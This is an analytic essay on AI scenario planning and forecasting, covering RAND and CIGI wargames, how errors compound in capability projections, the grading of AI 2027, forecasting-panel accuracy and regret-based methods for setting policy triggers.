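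*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a game called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, intelligence agencies report that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asks for government support because it has passed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI. A script sets the pace of AI progress, so nothing the players decide in the first turn can prevent the news in the second.

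Both pieces of news may be false, and the players spent much of their time on whether to believe them. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive measures, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Players often proposed more investment, looser energy rules and access to government data for AI companies. In a real crisis, these measures would later raise capability, but the script is too short to include that effect because it has only two turns.

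Another report in the series, RAND's *Infinite Potential* study of economic and social disruption, covers 26 games RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026. The games usually had 10 to 16 players and lasted two hours. The players included former officials, business and civil society leaders, and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia. In nearly every game, they warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining and unemployment systems could cope. They also worried that income tax revenue would shrink as the need for public spending rose. They found no easy answer to competition with China, because faster AI adoption could worsen unrest at home, while slower adoption could weaken the country's economic and geopolitical position.

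In Intelligence Rising, players have more influence over the technology. Teams act as governments and AI companies and decide which research to fund. A technology tree shows which advances must come before others, and dice help determine whether a project succeeds. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on 43 games over four years, reports that races destabilised the simulated world. Teams often reached international agreements, which then came under strain.

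This design makes capability depend on the players' choices, because a team that fears its rival can spend more and advance sooner. Suppose, for example, that a project succeeds on a roll of 5 or 6, and doubling the budget means that 3 and 4 also count as successes. These are not the game's actual rules. The chance of success within two turns is then 56% with the normal budget and 89% with the larger one. However, the results depend on the tree and the odds, which the designers have to invent.

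The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Canadian government's Privy Council Office held a scenario workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe in *AI National Security Scenarios*. The organisers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three arrangements of leading developers. From the 30 combinations they chose five, mostly extreme ones, because governments tend to neglect those. About 30 security officials, researchers and industry representatives discussed each scenario as it might look in 2030, without playing it out in turns.

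The organisers fixed the level of capability in each future, so participants could compare levels but could not see how a government's early decisions changed its later options. The choice of futures also shaped the discussion. Cass-Beggs and da Mota included superintelligence under reliable human control, although they consider it highly unlikely by 2030, because some companies and governments are aiming for it.

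Rich Girven of RAND says the goal of its games is preparedness, not prediction, and there are good reasons not to treat their results as forecasts. Players don't face voters or lose real soldiers, and few have the classified information that a president would see. They also respond to the crisis they are given, so when different groups in an economic crisis game all worry about unemployment, their agreement partly reflects the scenario.

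The number of independent observations is also small. Players in the same game influence one another, so six runs of Two Moonshots are closer to six observations than to one per player. Even if all six groups had made the same choice, that would be weak evidence about other groups. If only 61% of such groups would make that choice, all six groups in a sample would still make it about 5% of the time.

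RAND also used an internal AI tool to summarize the notes from its 26 economic games, and researchers then reviewed the summary. This kind of summary helps identify common concerns, but it may hide differences between groups. Publishing how many groups chose each option would make the games far more informative.

### When jobs and rivalry pull in opposite directions

The players' dilemma over China involves both the economy and national security, so it is a good test of what each method can show. The UK scenarios address it by contrasting two futures. In Take-Off, an arms race speeds up adoption, and unemployment rises above recession levels. In Augmented Growth, allies agree on safety standards and people keep most of their roles. But the two futures differ on every score except adoption, so a reader cannot tell how much of the difference in unemployment comes from the arms race and how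 much from better AI.

A detailed story can show how one event might lead to the next. In AI 2027, job losses make AI unpopular, but officials continue developing it because they fear that China would overtake them. The strength of that fear is the authors' assumption, so the story explains how rivalry could override public anger but does not show that it would.

Games and workshops can reveal connections that a writer has missed. The CIGI participants thought mass layoffs could cause unrest at the same time as cheap AI tools made lone attackers more dangerous, so an economic problem would become a security problem even if AI stopped improving. In the scenario where the United States alone controls a superintelligence, some expected running it constantly for defence to leave few benefits for ordinary people. Others feared that a rival would launch a nuclear strike before the gap became too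 large, the same reasoning Fearon attributes to a declining state. The discussions did not establish how likely or how large any of these effects would be.

An analyst could use an economic model to supply the effect sizes that an exercise leaves out. Suppose a game starts from the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario for 2030, with nearly 12% unemployment and AI in use for 60% of the tasks it can affect. If the players limit that use to 40%, the share of workers' tasks that AI performs falls from 30% to 20%, and the productivity gain falls from roughly 14% to 10%. The organisers could then calculate how far a rival without such a limit would pull ahead, and begin the next turn with that gap. Repeating the game with other groups and slower AI progress would help show whether players react mainly to the job losses or to the speed of that progress.

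## How errors accumulate, how past scenarios fared, and how planners can use them

When an analyst feeds a capability path into an economic model, or the model's results into a game, any errors carry over. Some grow and others almost disappear, depending on how far ahead the scenario extends and what lies between AI capability and the outcome the planner cares about.

### Small errors in the growth rate

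Suppose one analyst assumes that capability doubles every three months and another that it doubles every five. Both rates fall within the range of METR's estimates. After t months, the two projections differ by a factor of

2^(t/3 − t/5).

| Months | Growth if capability doubles every 3 months | Growth if it doubles every 5 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.7 |
| 12 | 16-fold | 5.3-fold | 3.0 |
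| 24 | 256-fold | 28-fold | 9.2 |
| 36 | 4,096-fold | 147-fold | 28 |

The ratio doubles every seven and a half months, whereas a projection that merely starts twice too high stays twice too high.

The projections for two years ahead differ ninefold, which matters to a government that has to fund its defences for a particular year. The disagreement looks milder if analysts compare the dates at which each path reaches a given level. The slower path always takes two thirds longer, so it reaches 256-fold growth after 40 months instead of 24.

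A bottleneck can keep most of this difference from affecting output. Suppose AI does half of a firm's work and its speed rises in proportion to capability, while the other half takes as long as before. If capability has grown x-fold, the firm's output is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/x) times its starting level.

| Months | Extra output, 3-month doubling | Extra output, 5-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 39% |
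| 12 | 88% | 68% |
| 24 | 99% | 93% |
| 36 | 100% | 99% |

Output can at most double, so the two output projections get closer again after the first year, even though the gap between their capability levels keeps growing.

A threshold can instead magnify the effect of an error. If the time horizon starts at 12 hours and an employer needs 167 hours, a month of full-time work, the faster path gets there after about 11 months and the slower one after 19. Between those dates, analysts using the two paths disagree completely about whether the employer can hand over such projects. Decisions about war can have thresholds too. In the earlier two-period example, cutting a rival's doubling time from seven months to four was enough to make attacking better than waiting. Analysts should therefore test how much an error changes the final consequence, since its effect on capability can be a poor guide.

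Errors in different inputs also combine. A projected gain might be the product of capability, adoption and benefit per use. If each is typically off by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3. If all three errors go in the same direction, it is off by a factor of eight. A Monte Carlo simulation that draws each input independently will therefore understate the uncertainty if the inputs rise and fall together.

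### Why a detailed story is improbable

A written scenario fails as a whole if any of its essential steps fails. If a story has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of happening, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them happen is

0.9^10 ≈ 35%.

With twenty such steps it is 12%.

The steps of an AI scenario are rarely independent, because many of them become likelier if AI progress is fast. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a fast world, in which each step has a 98% chance, and a 20% chance of a slow one, in which each has a 58% chance. Each step still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is now

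0.8 × 0.98^10 + 0.2 × 0.58^10 ≈ 65%.

If the steps either all happened or all failed together, the probability of the whole scenario would be 90%. Dependence between steps can also lower the probability. For example, large job losses might make a public backlash more likely, and so make the next advance in the scenario less likely.

This correction applies only if the 90% is each step's chance taken by itself. A writer who works forward period by period usually asks how likely the next event is given the events before it. If the answer is 90% every time, the chance of the whole story is 35%, and raising that figure to account for dependence between steps would count the dependence twice.

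Extra detail can nevertheless make a story feel more likely, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. "China steals an AI model, and the United States responds with cyberattacks" is easier to imagine than "The United States launches cyberattacks on China" because it includes a reason for the attacks. But the longer version can't be more probable, since it is true only in futures where the shorter one is true too.

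In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland, who helped write AI 2027, says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through specific hypotheses is valuable even if each one is unlikely. Detail also makes a scenario much easier to check. In the ten-step example, the whole story probably fails, but on average nine of its steps happen, so a reader who checks only whether the whole story came true would miss most of what it got right.

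### The grading of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first months with what happened. For each metric, the group estimates the pace of actual progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. The overall figure for 2025 was about 65%.

| Prediction for 2025 | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-year | 85% | 74.5% |
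| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First valuation of $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading American company's lead over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Scores on the programming test had started at 72%, so they rose by only about a fifth of the predicted gain. Most of the descriptive predictions held up better. For instance, the scenario predicted AI agents that could order food or edit a spreadsheet but struggled to attract regular users, and the group judges this correct. The group graded its own predictions, so an outside check would be useful, but it published the figures behind its grades.

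Some grades depend on what counts as the prediction. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error. AI's boost to software research received a very low grade. According to a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the graders, this mostly reflects a lower estimate of the initial boost, not slower growth.

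The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace, so the group averaged within categories first, which gives 58 to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Grouping is reasonable because the seven similar predictions are not independent tests, but the choice affects the projected dates. If the pace is r, an event n months into the scenario should arrive after n/r months. AI 2027's takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. A pace of 58% moves it to April 2028, and a pace of 84% to May 2027. The group's adjusted estimate, which allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, had the takeoff running from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

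The comparison with AI 2027 changed during 2026. By October, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put reality at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. METR then found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. If AI caused 80% of that increase, as METR guessed, then on a log scale AI sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, an AI-driven speed-up of this size is five months ahead of AI 2027.

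In the same November update, all the forecasters say a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters wrote the update quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusions.

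Within a year, the scenario went from well ahead of reality to behind it on one important measure. Its main claim is that the pace of progress will change, so stretching the whole timeline by a constant factor is a poor way to correct it. The November update rests heavily on one estimate for one company, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speed-up puts AI's contribution anywhere from 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold. thezvi thinks shorter forecasts are justified but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility. Treating it as a possibility seems the better reading of a single new measurement.

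### What the forecasting panels got wrong

Forecasting panels offer a broader test than a single scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records on other questions). The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey about a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was credited with solving 33% of them.

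The miss is real, but its size is uncertain. According to a reader's comment on the institute's article, the set contained 15 problems, so 33% means the model solved five. With so few problems, the statistical range runs from about 15% to 58%. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, but the problems change over time, so scores from different dates are hard to compare. Still, the institute had found the same kind of error in an earlier study, in which both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

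A newer set of forecasts is already close to failing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked in April and May how long the 80% time horizon would be at the end of 2026. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

| Group | Median forecast for end of 2026 | Position after METR's May update |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 18 minutes short |
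| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 24 minutes short |
| Public | 3 hours | Already exceeded |

The update came before the survey closed, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts' forecast implied a doubling time of about seven months, METR's long-run rate. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would pass both remaining forecasts within three weeks and reach about 12 hours by the end of the year. With a seven-month doubling time, it would still reach nearly seven hours by then. METR has had difficulty measuring newer models, so the final figure may be open to dispute.

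The same panel's longer forecast looks harder to defend. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. If the horizon grew from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in mid-2030, it would double about once every three years. The two medians may come from different people, but together they imply that progress will soon slow sharply, and the survey's results give no obvious reason for that.

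Todd offers two explanations for his errors, and both probably apply more widely. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also did not appreciate that, early in the S-shaped curve of scores on a test, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Other forecasters did not make the same mistake. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks overall. They were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, expecting a top score of 88% by the end of the year when the actual figure was 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher scores. It adds that forecasters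 can predict rapid gains on tests but still expect human-level AI late if they think the tests measure little that matters. The direction of the error depends on who is forecasting and on which test. The evidence that forecasters generally underestimate the pace of progress is fairly good for the institute's panels, but much weaker for people who follow AI closely.

Expertise does not settle whose forecasts to trust either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. Yet according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would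 affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave a 9% chance.

### Few tests of consequences

Nearly all these results concern AI capability. A scenario can predict capability correctly and still be wrong about its effects on jobs or armies, and far fewer forecasts of those effects have reached their target dates.

Revenue has the best record against forecasts. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and that the companies passed $100 billion by July. AI 2027 projected that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Use at work also grew faster than most of the panel expected. AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, compared with the expected 4%. Revenue and use show that customers want the product, but neither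 measures growth in economic output.

Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd notes that they were right. This is a weak test, because even the Anthropic Institute's modest and extreme scenarios barely diverge by the start of 2027.

The late-2025 survey includes forecasts that will provide better tests. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2032 at least three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. That outcome would be easy to check and hard to explain without AI. The panel also forecast the share of recruits at 15 large technology companies who have at most a year's experience. That share fell from 15% in 2023 to about 7% at the time of the survey, and the median expert expected it to stay near 7% through 2040. Forecasters disagreed about whether AI or general economic conditions explained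 the fall, so even an accurate forecast would not show whether AI was the cause.

The track record for military and political consequences consists of little more than a few isolated cases. In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a five-year scenario that people often cite as a success. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of his later co-authors, lists what the scenario got wrong. It put American restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022, and the predicted rise in AI propaganda did not happen. The systems' capabilities turned out easier to predict than what governments and propagandists did with them. This is also only one scenario, and people remember it partly because it did well.

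The military events in AI 2027, such as the confrontation over Taiwan, are set in 2027. The closest thing to a test so far is its forecast of the leading company's lead over its rivals, which it put at three to nine months. The actual lead was at most two months. This error matters for strategy because a government planning around one dominant laboratory would prepare for the wrong kind of race if several were almost level.

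### Why validation is so hard

Sarma and colleagues report in their RAND review that AGI forecasters do not yet have the means to check their work. AGI has not arrived, so nobody has a track record of predicting it, and skill on short, well-defined questions may not carry over. The review cites an analysis of 95 older AI timeline predictions, which found experts' forecasts indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from forecasts that had already failed. Weather and economic forecasting improved through decades of competition between research groups, whereas influential models of AI timelines usually come from a single team and, like Davidson's, lack systematic outside checks. The mistakes in AI 2027's timeline model and published graph show why such checks matter.

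The tests used to score forecasts can be unreliable. Developers have a reason to train for well-known tests, and test questions can leak into training data. In one experiment, GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options in a widely used knowledge test 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions. Developers also often report higher scores than outside evaluators find.

Benchmarks may also lack independence from the developers whose models they test. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed them were not told. FrontierMath is also one of Todd's strongest examples. He forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, and by September the best AI had reached 94%. OpenAI's access does not show that it trained on the problems, and a gap this large probably reflects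 real progress. Still, an analyst should put more weight on tests that developers have never seen.

Bold forecasts can help bring about the progress they predict, but they may also provoke regulation that slows it. If a government paused AI development because of AI 2027, the scenario would look wrong even if it had correctly described what would have happened without the pause. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may all make the same mistake. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasts.

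### Choosing a plan without settling on one path

Planners have to make decisions before the forecasting matures. Sarma and colleagues recommend strategies that work reasonably well in several plausible futures, and robust decision making offers a procedure for developing them. The analyst tests each plan against many futures, looks for the conditions under which it fails, and then changes the plan or adds a fallback. Someone still has to judge how likely those conditions are, but only after the analysis has shown which ones matter.

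Planners can compare plans by regret, which is how much more a plan costs on a given path than the best available plan would have. Suppose a government can prepare early, wait for a warning sign or do nothing. The costs below are invented and include spending and damage.

| Plan | Slow growth | Middle growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare early | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait for a trigger | 1 | 2 | 6 |
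| Do nothing | 0 | 3 | 10 |

The lowest costs on the three paths are 0, 2 and 2. Subtracting them gives the regrets.

| Plan | Slow | Middle | Fast | Largest regret | Largest regret if preparing early costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare early | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Wait for a trigger | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 5 |

A planner who wants to minimize the largest possible regret should prepare early if early preparation costs 2. If it costs 5, waiting is better, because waiting costs only 1 more than early preparation even on the fast path. The two plans tie when early preparation costs 3.

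This method needs no probabilities, but its answer depends on which paths the analyst includes. Without the fast path, the largest regret is 2 for preparing early and 1 for the other two plans. Adding an even worse path could justify almost any spending. Sarma and colleagues warn that planners can stretch the argument for precaution in this way, and that the harms of excessive precaution are easy to overlook. Money spent on a speculative danger cannot be spent on present ones, and nobody can measure how much research a badly designed rule prevented.

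Rough probabilities therefore help as a check. If early preparation costs 2, it is cheaper on average than waiting when fast growth is more than a quarter as likely as slow growth. If it costs 5, fast growth has to be at least 75% likely. A planner can judge whether the likelihood is above or below such a threshold without a precise forecast.

The costs themselves are harder to estimate, because each estimate depends on a condition, such as how much damage fast growth would do if the government had prepared. Sarma and colleagues argue that officials have underused forecasts partly because knowing that an event has a 20% chance does not help them judge whether a given policy would change it. AI may eventually help with these conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions.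 But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, the AI systems of that time did significantly worse on them, and the experts interviewed thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions. Planners should not yet treat a good score on ordinary questions as proof that an AI system can compare policies.

### Setting triggers early enough

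Waiting costs so much on the fast path because the response comes too late. If preparation takes P months and capability doubles every d months, the trigger has to be at

danger level × 2^(−P/d).

Suppose the danger begins at a time horizon of 1,000 hours, about six months of full-time work, and preparation takes a year. The trigger should be about 190 hours if the doubling time is five months, and about 63 hours if it is three months. If the government picks 190 hours and the doubling time turns out to be three months, it has seven months left and finishes almost five months late. If it picks 63 hours and the doubling time turns out to be five months, it finishes eight months early. The time needed to test a system and agree on the result adds to the preparation time, P, and lowers the trigger further.

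Neither level is within the range that METR can currently measure reliably, so a government would need other signals as well. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans when AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, or when it automates more than half of AI research. Laboratories could track the second signal internally, but outsiders could not verify it without access to their records.

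The right signal also depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on demonstrated capability, and help for workers on observed job losses and wages. However, laws, budgets and retraining programmes take years to set up, so governments should prepare them in advance and wait for the signal only to use them. Support for research should continue whatever the timeline, because stopping and restarting it is expensive. Acting early is more valuable in some cases than in others, as Sytsma's rivalry model showed for leads that come from investment.

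Sarma and colleagues doubt that governments should commit to automatic responses. AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Experts also disagree about what a result means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody could have specified beforehand. But a trigger that leads only to another discussion gives little protection if capability doubles every three months. A workable compromise would make the cheap, reversible steps automatic, such as extra testing or a security review, and require officials to decide on the expensive ones by a fixed date.

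Any such plan should also cover the case where the trigger never occurs. thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a fast path allows, and equally bad if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback. For example, a government that hired all its AI evaluators on contracts ending in 2028 would be well prepared for fast progress but might have no evaluators left if progress were slower.
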